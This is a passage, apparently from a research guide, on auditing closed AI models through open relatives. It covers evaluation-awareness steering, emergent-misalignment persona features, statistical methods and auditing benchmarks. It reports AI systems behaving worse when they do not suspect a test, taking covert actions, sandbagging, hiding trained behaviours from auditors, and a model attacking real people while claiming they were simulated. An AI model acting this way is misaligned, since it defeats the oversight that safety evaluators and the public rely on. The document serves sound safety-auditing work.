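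How often an open relative mentions being tested also depends on its stage of training. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 from three stages of post-training. The model mentioned being tested about equally often after the first two stages, and much more often after the last, which used reinforcement learning. But Heidari and colleagues found that the direction separating tests from ordinary use hardly changed across these stages (cosines of at least 0.998). Two models can therefore have nearly the same direction and still differ in how often they mention being tested.

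Open models are also changing quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models, many of which are open, had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. An open relative that predates this change may show no effect because it rarely recognises tests.

### What developers found inside closed models

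OpenAI and Apollo Research produced the clearest numbers for a closed model in their joint experiment, where they edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed reasoning about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. The starting rates differ, so the second experiment didn't simply reverse the first, but both suggest that o3 took covert actions less often when its reasoning mentioned an evaluation.

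The o3 experiment changed the text that the model was continuing. Anthropic instead intervened on activations, inhibiting representations related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo Research reports that this caused "some increase in certain forms of misaligned behavior". This intervention is the closest published counterpart to the steering experiments on open models, but Apollo Research gives no effect size.

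More figures are available on how common awareness is than on what it does. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic's internal methods found unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. cheema compares the newer Mythos 5.2 with three earlier models by the share of audit transcripts in which a judge connected awareness to a choice the model made: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 6.5% and 43% figures come from different methods, so they don't show a sevenfold rise.

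What models write is becoming a less reliable guide to what they recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on two successive Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned being evaluated unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's pre-deployment testing, that many properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Editing a model's reasoning, as in the o3 experiment, reveals less when the model recognises tests without writing about them.

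In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, the closed model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated as part of the evaluation. The belief that it was in a test accompanied harmful behaviour, as in the Llama experiment but contrary to the usual pattern. That belief may not have caused the attacks, however. Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its claims about simulation may have been an excuse.

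### The overlap objection

Suppose that steering a model away from "test" makes it refuse less often. The model may have stopped recognising the test and so become less careful. Or the steering direction may overlap with the one that controls refusal, so that steering weakens refusal directly, whether or not the model still recognised the test.

The size of this side effect is easy to calculate. Let *d* be the test direction and *r* the refusal direction, both of length one, and let *c* be the cosine between them. Subtracting α*d* from the activations *h* changes their component along *r* to

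(*h* − α*d*)·*r* = *h*·*r* − α*c*

With a cosine of 0.3 and a strength of 10, the refusal component falls by 3. Steering with random directions doesn't control for this overlap. In a space of *n* dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√*n* with any given direction, which is 0.014 when *n* is 5,000. At the same strength, a random direction would change the refusal component by only about 0.14. The steering direction could easily have a larger effect than random directions even if none of that effect came through awareness.

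Earlier work has found evidence of such overlaps. Feng and colleagues cite Yuxiao Li and colleagues, who found that steering vectors for quite different properties changed how often jailbreaks succeeded because the vectors overlapped with a refusal direction. Zhuang and Aranguri cite Read and colleagues, who found that unrelated control vectors can match vectors made to suppress evaluation awareness.

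Feng and colleagues tested the objection in QwQ-32B by changing individual neurons. Each layer of the model computes thousands of numbers, called neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's value, to the activations. They used a judge model to find sentences in which QwQ's reasoning mentioned being tested. For each neuron, they took the difference between its average value in those sentences and its average in the other sentences of the same runs, and divided it by the standard deviation. They then fixed the neurons with the largest standardized differences at their average values from the other sentences.

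Fixing 5,000 neurons almost eliminated stated awareness in QwQ and the three versions of OLMo 3. The rate fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

Refusals also became less common in QwQ, but mostly not because the model had stopped writing about tests. On questions where it mentioned no test either with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

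To measure the overlap, they repeated the intervention without letting it change the refusal component. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, they used

Δ − (Δ·*r*)*r*

This removes the part of Δ that lies along the refusal direction and keeps the rest. Stated awareness stayed low, but refusal partly recovered. Comparing the refusal rates with no intervention, the plain intervention and this modified one gave three shares of the total fall in refusal:

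| Explanation | Share of the fall in refusal |
|---|---|
| The neurons act directly on the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| The reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
| Unstated awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The ranges cover interventions on different numbers of neurons. The 4–10% estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The last row is an upper limit on the effect of unstated awareness because it also includes every other internal change. With a single refusal direction from one layer, the estimates for the first row were 35% and 55%.

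So the objection is at least partly right for this model. If half of the 20-point effect in the running example came from weakening refusal directly, the open relative's unsafe rate with M (awareness) off would be about 15%, not 25%.

Whether to subtract that half depends on what M means. A defender of steering could reply that awareness makes the model safer because test cues activate these neurons, which then cause refusal, so removing their effect on refusal is a proper part of switching M off. A critic could answer that the same neurons may also respond to dangerous requests, whether or not the model suspects a test. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may select neurons with several functions. One of the selected neurons promotes words such as "test" and "testing", and another promotes "refuse" and "avoid". If the critic is right, neurons of the second kind should also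 respond to a dangerous request from an obviously real user, which an auditor could check in an open model.

The same objection applies to Anthropic's experiments on closed models. If the representations Anthropic inhibited also affected refusal or general caution, misaligned behaviour could have increased even if awareness had no effect of its own.

### Measures of awareness that don't agree

A comparison between open and closed models also assumes that both sets of experiments measured the same thing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared six measures across its open models, including how well a model distinguishes tests from real conversations when asked, how well a probe does so from its activations, and how much its compliance changes with the framing of a request. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was significant. Models that were better at recognising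 tests changed their behaviour less when the framing of harmful requests changed (a correlation of −0.79).

The correlation between recognising tests when asked and the probe's accuracy was −0.11. The study shows that an auditor can't assume a model that scores high on one measure will also score high on another. It doesn't show that the other measures are unrelated, because with 32 to 36 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.34 would not be significant.

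The format of the prompt accounts for some of the disagreement. Gemma 2 9B apparently relied on format to distinguish tests from real conversations. Its AUROC was 0.676, but this fell to 0.508, roughly chance, on a set of prompts in which both tests and real requests could look like benchmark questions.

Checking whether an internal method detects awareness at all is also hard, because nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this by training the open model Qwen3.5-27B to label its own runs. It put the symbol § in its answer when it took a prompt for a test, but did not mention tests in its reasoning. When the system prompt described the model as one of those that use the symbol, § appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. The HarmBench figure was 94.3%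 when the system prompt also said that the interaction was an evaluation.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the activations before it appeared. They used ten probes, one of them based on prompts from Anthropic, along with two newer kinds of method that translate activations into words. None consistently did better than chance. They had built all these methods on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the model represents tests. But an auditor who takes a probe from an open model and applies it to a descendant faces the same problem. The result is also a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's 6.5% figure for Mythos Preview, which came from similar methods.

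### Would open models have predicted the effect of awareness?

With the results converted to the effect of *reducing* awareness, the open and closed models compare as follows:

| Model | Intervention | Effect of reducing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (open) | Fixing 30,000 neurons | Refusal falls by 10 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | Steering at three layers | Compliance with harmful requests falls by 7.5 points |
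| o3 (closed) | Removing aware reasoning | Covert actions rise by 11 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview (closed) | Inhibiting representations | Some misaligned behaviour rises |

An auditor who studied only QwQ would have predicted the direction correctly for all three closed models, while one who studied only Llama would have been wrong about all three. An auditor who followed the rule of using several families and studied both would have had no clear prediction. Donnelly and colleagues note that even Abdelnabi and Salem's steering effects varied in direction from model to model.

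The three numerical effects are all around 10 points, but this similarity means little because refusing a harmful request and acting covertly are different behaviours, and the effect of steering depends on the strength the researchers choose. There is no number to compare for the two Claude models. The auditor would therefore have had no sound basis for predicting the size of the effect.

The evidence about the mechanism is mixed. Editing o3's reasoning nearly doubled its covert actions. An auditor might have expected little change based on QwQ, where mentions of a test in the reasoning accounted for at most about a tenth of the fall in refusal. Other open models might have led to a better prediction. Zhuang and Aranguri cite work by Aranguri and Bloom in which the sentence mentioning the test drove the change in compliance in the open model Kimi K2.5. But Donnelly and colleagues cite a study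 by Knecht and colleagues that found at most small effects in open reasoning models.

Weak evidence suggests that evaluation awareness and refusal are linked in a closed model, as they are in QwQ. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, Mythos Preview mentioned being evaluated about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. This evidence is second-hand and covers only what the model wrote, so it can't show whether the same neurons are involved.

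### Persona features in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment allows a closer comparison, because researchers used nearly the same method on open and closed models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models misbehaved well beyond that subject. For example, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

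The researchers, who work at OpenAI, looked for the cause inside the model in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at GPT-4o's middle layer down into 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
3. They steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, while allowing at most 10% of answers to become incoherent.
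4. They read the texts that activated each of these ten features most strongly.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed misalignment. Several other features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these personas because they make bad advice more likely, which also brings out their other behaviour.

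The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary tests first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

### The same search in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The two studies compare as follows:

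| | GPT-4o | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Bad training data | Advice on eight subjects; insecure code | Medical, legal and security advice |
| Comparison | The model before fine-tuning | The same model fine-tuned on good advice |
| Features steered | The 1,000 with the largest increases | About 30 per model, chosen partly by meaning |
| Strongest feature | Toxic persona | Harmful jailbreak persona, in Gemma 3 |

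Fine-tuning on bad advice made 17% to 35% of the open models' answers misaligned. Steering Gemma 3 with its strongest feature made 62% of its answers misaligned. Steering also reduced the rate in some fine-tuned models to about 1%. But only a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment, and Llama and Qwen had the fewest that did. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it.

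The features resemble GPT-4o's in meaning partly because of how Vetter and colleagues chose them. They read descriptions of the candidates and, following the earlier work, favoured those about jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation and sarcasm. But they also steered with features drawn at random from the same lists of 200, and these almost never caused misalignment. So the selection method doesn't explain why features with these meanings had much more effect than others.

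Other agreements depend less on a shared method. Soligo and colleagues studied open models at about the same time as the GPT-4o study, without using sparse autoencoders, and found that fine-tuning on different subjects produced similar misalignment directions. The version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern of active features, which fits Li, Dai and colleagues' finding that the code direction in Olmo was nearly at right angles to the medical one.

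The two studies also found similar results with human-written training data. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the web pages that most strongly activated the harmful features didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did change their behaviour. After training on human-written data, Wang and colleagues likewise saw broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Strengthening a persona is probably not the whole explanation in either case, since the form of the training data matters too.

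### Would open models have predicted GPT-4o?

An auditor with only the open-model results on emergent misalignment would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect in GPT-4o. All four open models contained features that increased misalignment when the researchers added them, so the auditor could reasonably have expected GPT-4o to contain such features, and subtracting them to reduce misalignment.

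The auditor could not have predicted the size of the effect. The best features ranged from weak in some open models to 62% in Gemma 3, and the two studies scored misalignment differently. Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition that excluded answers that only expressed a desire for power.

The auditor would have been right about the general kind of feature behind the behaviour but not its details. One of Gemma 2's three strongest features produced declarations of world domination, while GPT-4o's strongest produced answers in the style of a comic villain. The auditor also couldn't have calculated GPT-4o's misalignment direction from an open model's, since Syed's attempts to transfer such directions between model families all failed at least one control.

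Emergent misalignment probably did better than evaluation awareness because the researchers caused it themselves. They gave the open and closed models similar training and compared the results. Evaluation awareness comes from each developer's own training, which an outside auditor can't repeat. Wang and colleagues also describe their case as relatively easy to audit because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a judge model could easily detect it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. An auditor who wants to know whether a closed model picked up an unknown misbehaviour during months of training has none of these advantages.

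### Why agreement after the fact is weaker evidence

Most of the open results in these comparisons came after the closed ones. Vetter and colleagues knew what OpenAI had found in GPT-4o and used OpenAI's method, so they replicated a result rather than predicting one. Researchers who already know the answer can, even unintentionally, choose the models, layers and steering strengths that reproduce it. The QwQ steering results are a partial exception, because Abdelnabi and Salem first published them in May 2025, before the o3 results appeared. But a prediction also requires someone to say beforehand that o3 would behave like QwQ rather than like some other open model.

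Direction is also easy to predict. A coin toss for each behaviour would get both right a quarter of the time. Many researchers already expected models to behave worse when they don't suspect a test, so predicting this correctly adds little support for using open relatives.

Selective publication can make open and closed models appear to agree more often than they do. Suppose researchers compare the models on 20 behaviours and the results agree on ten. If they publish all ten agreements but only two disagreements, readers will see agreement in ten cases out of 12, or 83%, when the true rate is 50%. (These numbers are invented, since nobody outside the companies knows how many internal experiments go unpublished.) Developers also choose which closed models to experiment on and which results to report. An auditor could get better evidence by registering a prediction with a developer before the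 developer runs an internal experiment, provided the developer agrees to publish the result whether or not the prediction was right.

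## Carrying out the audit and reporting it

A prediction about a closed model is worth most when the auditor writes it down before testing the model, together with the result that would prove it wrong. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. State the claim, and the result from the target that would refute it.
2. Run the internal experiments in several open relatives, and register the predictions that follow.
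3. Record the target's exact version, and keep checking that it hasn't changed.
4. Assign framings to tasks at random.
5. Add a behaviour that the relatives should predict badly, and a few tasks on which the target should certainly act unsafely.
6. Run the planned number of tests on the target.
7. Work out how wrong each assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.
8. Write the verdict, including every prediction that failed.

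### Registering the predictions

In the running example, the claim is that the target acts unsafely in less than 30% of runs when M (its awareness of being tested) is off. Suppose the auditor switches M off in five relatives from different families, with 400 runs in each, and finds unsafe rates of 18%, 22%, 25%, 28% and 32%. The average is 25%, compared with 5% when M is on. If the target behaves like the average relative and framing acts only through M, its unsafe rate can't exceed 25% under any framing, so a rate clearly above that would refute the prediction.

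The registration should name the relatives, the procedure for switching M off, the judge, the framings, the number of runs and the statistical test. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, is a good example. The researchers committed to their criteria before querying any of three held-out open models, and named a fourth in advance as a replacement. If they fixed their test software after running a held-out model, that model no longer counted as held out. They later tested two closed Claude models under the same rules and labelled those results exploratory, as the plan had specified.

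It matters who keeps the registration. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), which tests a small model under outside checks, warns that a version stamp in the researchers' own archive isn't equivalent to an entry in an independent registry. An auditor who wants to keep the predictions secret for a while can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

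Readers also need to know which predictions failed, so that they can judge how far to trust the researchers' next one. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that AI agents' software keeps, reports the outcomes of all 59 predictions registered for its later experiments. Of these, 45 held as written, one held wherever its condition arose, 11 failed, and two depended on another prediction that had failed.

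### Keeping the model fixed

The company that runs a closed model can change it during the audit. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only five document a name that stays tied to one fixed snapshot. The name deepseek-chat, for instance, pointed to a succession of models across ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine lets outsiders verify that the model answering them is the one in the published safety evaluation.

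The same model can behave differently depending on which service provides it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface does not. An auditor should therefore record the model's name, provider and settings, and should run the open relatives on their own machines where possible.

Changes are cheap to detect if the interface returns log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the one-letter prompt "x" repeatedly and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the researchers average them for each token and compare two periods:

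S = (1/*k*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ − *b̄*ᵢ|

Here *ā*ᵢ and *b̄*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods, and *k* is the number of tokens. To test whether S is larger than expected by chance, the method shuffles the responses between the periods many times and recalculates S each time. In tests on small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

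Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes across 189 model endpoints. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models that other companies were hosting. No provider confirmed a change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. For interfaces that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which the model is about equally likely to give different outputs, since a small change to the model can alter which one it gives.

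The auditor should send such prompts before, during and after the audit, and mix the framings in random order throughout. If all the test-like prompts ran on Monday and all the deployment-like ones on Friday, a model update on Wednesday could look like an effect of framing.

### Controls that should fail

The auditor should include a behaviour that ought not to transfer from the relatives to the target, because correct predictions mean little if the method would have seemed correct whatever the target did. How often a model mentions being tested is a good choice, because it depends heavily on the last stage of training. If experiments on the relatives predict this accurately too, the auditor may have misunderstood why the other predictions work, or may have made all the predictions too vague to fail.

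When an audit finds no problem, the auditor needs to check that the test could have detected one. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), which tests whether models improperly use later tokens when processing earlier ones, accepts a finding of no fault only if the same test detects a known fault in the same copy of the model. An auditor can similarly add a few tasks that openly instruct the target to exploit a flaw. If the judge marks none of those runs as unsafe, either the target refused every time or the test isn't working, and the auditor has to find out which before reporting that the target behaved well.

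### How many runs are enough

Suppose the target acts unsafely in 30 of 100 runs under a new framing. The observed rate is above 25%, but a model with a true rate of 25% would produce at least 30 unsafe runs about 15% of the time. This doesn't refute the prediction at the 95% level. With 120 unsafe runs in 400 the rate is again 30%, and the usual 95% interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400)

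or about 25.5% to 34.5%. This excludes 25%, so the prediction fails.

The auditor might want more than 400 runs. If the true rate is 30%, an audit of that size has only about a 60% chance of refuting the 25% ceiling. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 610 runs.

The more framings an auditor tries, the more likely it is that at least one will produce a false refutation by chance. A model with a true unsafe rate of 25% has about a 1.3% chance of producing 120 or more unsafe runs in 400. With three framings and an overall error limit of 5%, the limit for each framing is 1.7%, so the refutation stands. With five framings, the limit is 1%, and the same result is not strong enough to refute the claim. An auditor who tried five framings but reported only three would therefore overstate the evidence.

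All of this assumes 400 independent runs. If the auditor used 20 tasks and ran each 20 times, runs of the same task would probably resemble each other. If their correlation were 0.2, the formula for overlapping relatives shows that the 400 runs would give only as much information as 400/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 83, independent runs. The interval would widen to 20–40%, so 120 unsafe runs would no longer refute anything.

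Running many tasks once each gives a better estimate of an overall rate than running a few tasks many times, but finding the dangerous tasks requires running each one repeatedly. An agent that causes damage on one in ten runs of a task will look safe in 90% of single runs, but in only 3% of sets of 32 runs.

If the auditor sees no unsafe acts in 300 runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/300, or 1%. This limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, and the rate could be much higher with M off. If M was on in 90% of the runs, only about 30 runs had M off, and the 95% upper limit for those conditions is nearly 10%.

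### Stopping early without cheating

An auditor who watches the results arrive will be tempted to stop as soon as they look decisive. But ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if the auditor fixed the number of runs beforehand. Checking after every run gives the auditor many chances to mistake a random fluctuation for a real effect.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies anytime-valid statistics to experiments inside models. These methods produce an interval after every run, with a guarantee that the whole series of intervals contains the true value with a probability of at least 95%. The auditor can therefore stop at any point. The simplest version starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a half-width of √(log(2/δ)/(2*n*)) for a fixed number of runs *n* and an error limit δ. It then replaces δ with

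δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

These smaller limits add up to δ over all possible values of *n*. With δ at 5% and 400 runs, the half-width grows from 6.8 to 14.2 percentage points.

A second version is based on betting and usually gives much narrower intervals. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the target's unsafe rate is above 25%. With a bet of size λ, an unsafe run multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.75λ and a safe run by 1 − 0.25λ. If the true rate is 25% or less, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches $20, the auditor can therefore reject the 25% ceiling at the 95% level, no matter how many times they have checked the results.

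With λ at 0.267, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.933. After 120 unsafe runs in 400, the gambler has about $13, less than the $20 needed. At the same rate of unsafe runs, the gambler reaches $20 after about 470 runs. The test needs the extra 70 runs because it allows early stopping, and it would need more if the gambler had chosen a worse λ.

Asiaee tested the method on GPT-2 Small, an early open model, with the task of completing sentences about two named people. In each run, the experimenter restored a set of attention heads and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For a set of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 runs to establish that the average was at least 0.90, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

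The result holds only for the kind of intervention tested. In another test, Asiaee simplified an image classifier by removing half the units in one layer, then swapped internal values between images in both versions. The best simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. An auditor who reports that switching M off raises the unsafe rate should likewise state the strength of the intervention and the prompts used.

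Auditors may also want to concentrate on prompts that seem likely to cause failures. They can do this without biasing the result if they weight each run by its planned probability divided by its actual probability. For example, if the plan called for 10% programming tasks and the auditor made them 37% of the runs, each programming run would count 0.27 times (0.1/0.37) and each other run 1.43 times (0.9/0.63). In Asiaee's tests, this method rarely needed fewer runs than ordinary random sampling.

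As Asiaee points out, these methods solve a problem of estimation and leave identification untouched, so they can't show what a direction represents.

### Why more models help more than more prompts

The five relatives' rates with M off have a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The 95% prediction interval for a sixth model like them is

25 ± 2.78 × 5.4 × √(1 + 1/5)

or about 9% to 41%, where 2.78 is the *t* multiplier for five models. Part of the spread comes from having only 400 runs per relative, but removing that part hardly helps. With unlimited runs in each relative, the margin would fall from 16 points to about 15. With ten relatives and the same spread, it would fall to 13.

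The prediction of "at most 25%" was too precise. A result of 120 in 400 (30%) shows that the target doesn't match the average relative, but it is well within the relatives' range. The auditor should register both the average and the range, and state which one the safety claim depends on. Here the claim requires a rate of at most 30%, but the relatives' rates reach 41%, so the auditor can tell before prompting the target that the relatives don't support the claim.

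The top of the range stays below 30% only if the standard deviation across five relatives is about 1.6 points or less. The number of runs matters at that level, because 400 runs per relative give each estimate a standard error of about 2.2 points from sampling alone.

The best evidence of how much models differ in an audit comes from *AuditBench*, a benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. An investigator agent (a second language model with auditing tools) examined each version and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

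Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of the hardest. The two types had the same base model and list of behaviours and differed only in their training. An auditor who had tested only the easiest type would have had an estimate far too optimistic for the hardest, and more runs on that type would have reduced the random error but not this bias.

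### Which auditing tools work

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and most sets added one further method:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
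| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text without the usual chat format. The agent can also "prefill" the first words of the model's answer, or have the model write the user's next message. The helper model makes these methods much more effective by writing many varied prompts at once. Without it, agents often used the methods badly or not at all. All three are black-box methods, but they need more control over the format than many commercial interfaces allow.

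Tools that read or change activations were less successful. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with them than with chat alone. That training targeted confessions in conversation, so if anything it should have hindered the black-box tools.

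These results should discourage auditors who hope internal tools will reveal an unknown problem. They are less relevant to the running example, where the auditor already has a hypothesis and uses an internal intervention to test it. The results also depend on the agent's skill. Some tools found useful evidence that the agent misread, such as internal features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests.

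Human auditors have struggled too, even with full access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK's AISI prepared five open models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid their abilities in tests, and three were harmless. A blue team had the weights of all five and 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It classified one model correctly and suspected all three harmless models. The only model it recommended for deployment was a sandbagger.

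That sandbagger, called Cedar, had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model unless it saw a password, so reading its answers revealed little. Probes for deception did better, but they also reacted to harmless quirks that the red team had added, such as frequent double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the probes. With a further 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team got two of its five judgments right. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but it wrongly cleared the other sandbagger.

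Training on a single correct example restored the sandbaggers' full abilities, but it sometimes also improved harmless models, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The game had one blue team and five models, too few to estimate how often such audits fail in general. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that auditors today can usually find hidden goals that researchers deliberately trained into a model, if the model is aware of them, but that future models may make this much harder.

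### Testing how fragile the conclusion is

For each assumption, the auditor should calculate the point at which the conclusion would change. The judge is a good place to start. If it catches a share *s* of unsafe runs and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, then

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the judge catches 80% of unsafe runs (*s*) and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones (*f*), an observed unsafe rate of 30% means a true rate of about 36%. If it catches every unsafe run but wrongly flags 6.7% of safe ones, the true rate is 25% and the apparent refutation disappears. People can estimate both shares by labelling a sample of runs. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because AISI's monitor may miss some cases.

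The next assumption is that framing acts only through M. If that is true and M makes the target safer, the unsafe rate with M off must be at least as high as the rate under any framing. With 120 unsafe runs out of 400 under one framing, the best estimate of that minimum is 30%, with a lower limit of 25.5%. The claim "below 30%" could still be true only if the target's observed rate was high by chance. If the assumption is false, the result is not evidence about M, but the target still acted unsafely in 30% of runs under that framing.

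### Three designs

The cheapest design combines experiments on the relatives with black-box tests of the target. At the GPT-5.2 prices and run lengths used earlier, 1,500 runs of the target cost about $370. Most of the expense is staff time and the experiments on the relatives. This design can measure how the target behaves on the tested prompts and refute a prediction based on the relatives, but it can't measure what M does in the target.

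In the second design, the developer also runs a small set of internal checks. The auditor sends the developer the prompts, the judge, and the procedure for finding M and switching it off. The auditor also seals the predicted results with a third party. The developer runs the procedure on the target, with random directions as controls, and reports the unsafe rates before anyone opens the predictions. Sealing the predictions stops the auditor from adjusting them and the developer from tuning the intervention to match them. The developer doesn't have to release weights or activations.

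No published audit appears to have used this design. It also would not meet the definition of an audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which requires outsiders to verify a company's claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. Here the outsider still has to trust the developer to run the right model and report the results honestly. The auditor could include a few checks on a published model for which it already knows the results. These would catch careless work, but a dishonest developer could run them properly and falsify the rest.

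In the third design, the auditor registers predictions and collects black-box results while a model is closed, then checks the predictions once its weights are released. This is a masked-target test in which the target really was closed at the time.

xAI made one such release with Grok 2.5, which it trained and used in 2024 before publishing it, according to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*. The files take up about 500 GB, and running the model requires eight GPUs with at least 40 GB of memory each. The licence permits free research use, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. An auditor can't count on the next release, however. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported a promise that implied a release around February 2026, and there is no sign that xAI has kept it.

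The closed period can also be very short. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The weights came out on schedule (Ferreira, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3*). An auditor would have needed the predictions and test prompts ready before the launch.

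| Design | Added cost | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives and black-box tests | None | The target's unsafe rate on tested prompts; failures of the relatives' predictions | The effect of M in the target |
| The same, with sealed checks by the developer | The developer's time and cooperation | The unsafe rate when the developer switches M off in the target | Whether the developer reported honestly; whether the procedure isolates M |
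| Retrospective checks | Hardware for a large model; a wait of days to years | The error of the predictions for a model that was closed | Whether newer closed models are similar |

For a claim about M in a current model, the second design gives the most evidence for the resources it requires. Retrospective checks are more useful for judging how much to trust the method, because anyone can repeat them. However, they may make the method look more reliable than it is, since companies that release their models may train them differently from companies that never do, and the released weights lack the filters and hidden instructions of the commercial service.

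### How audits go wrong

Most of these failures leave traces that a reader can look for:

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The auditor chose the relatives after seeing results | The list differs from the registered one, or gives no reason for leaving out obvious candidates |
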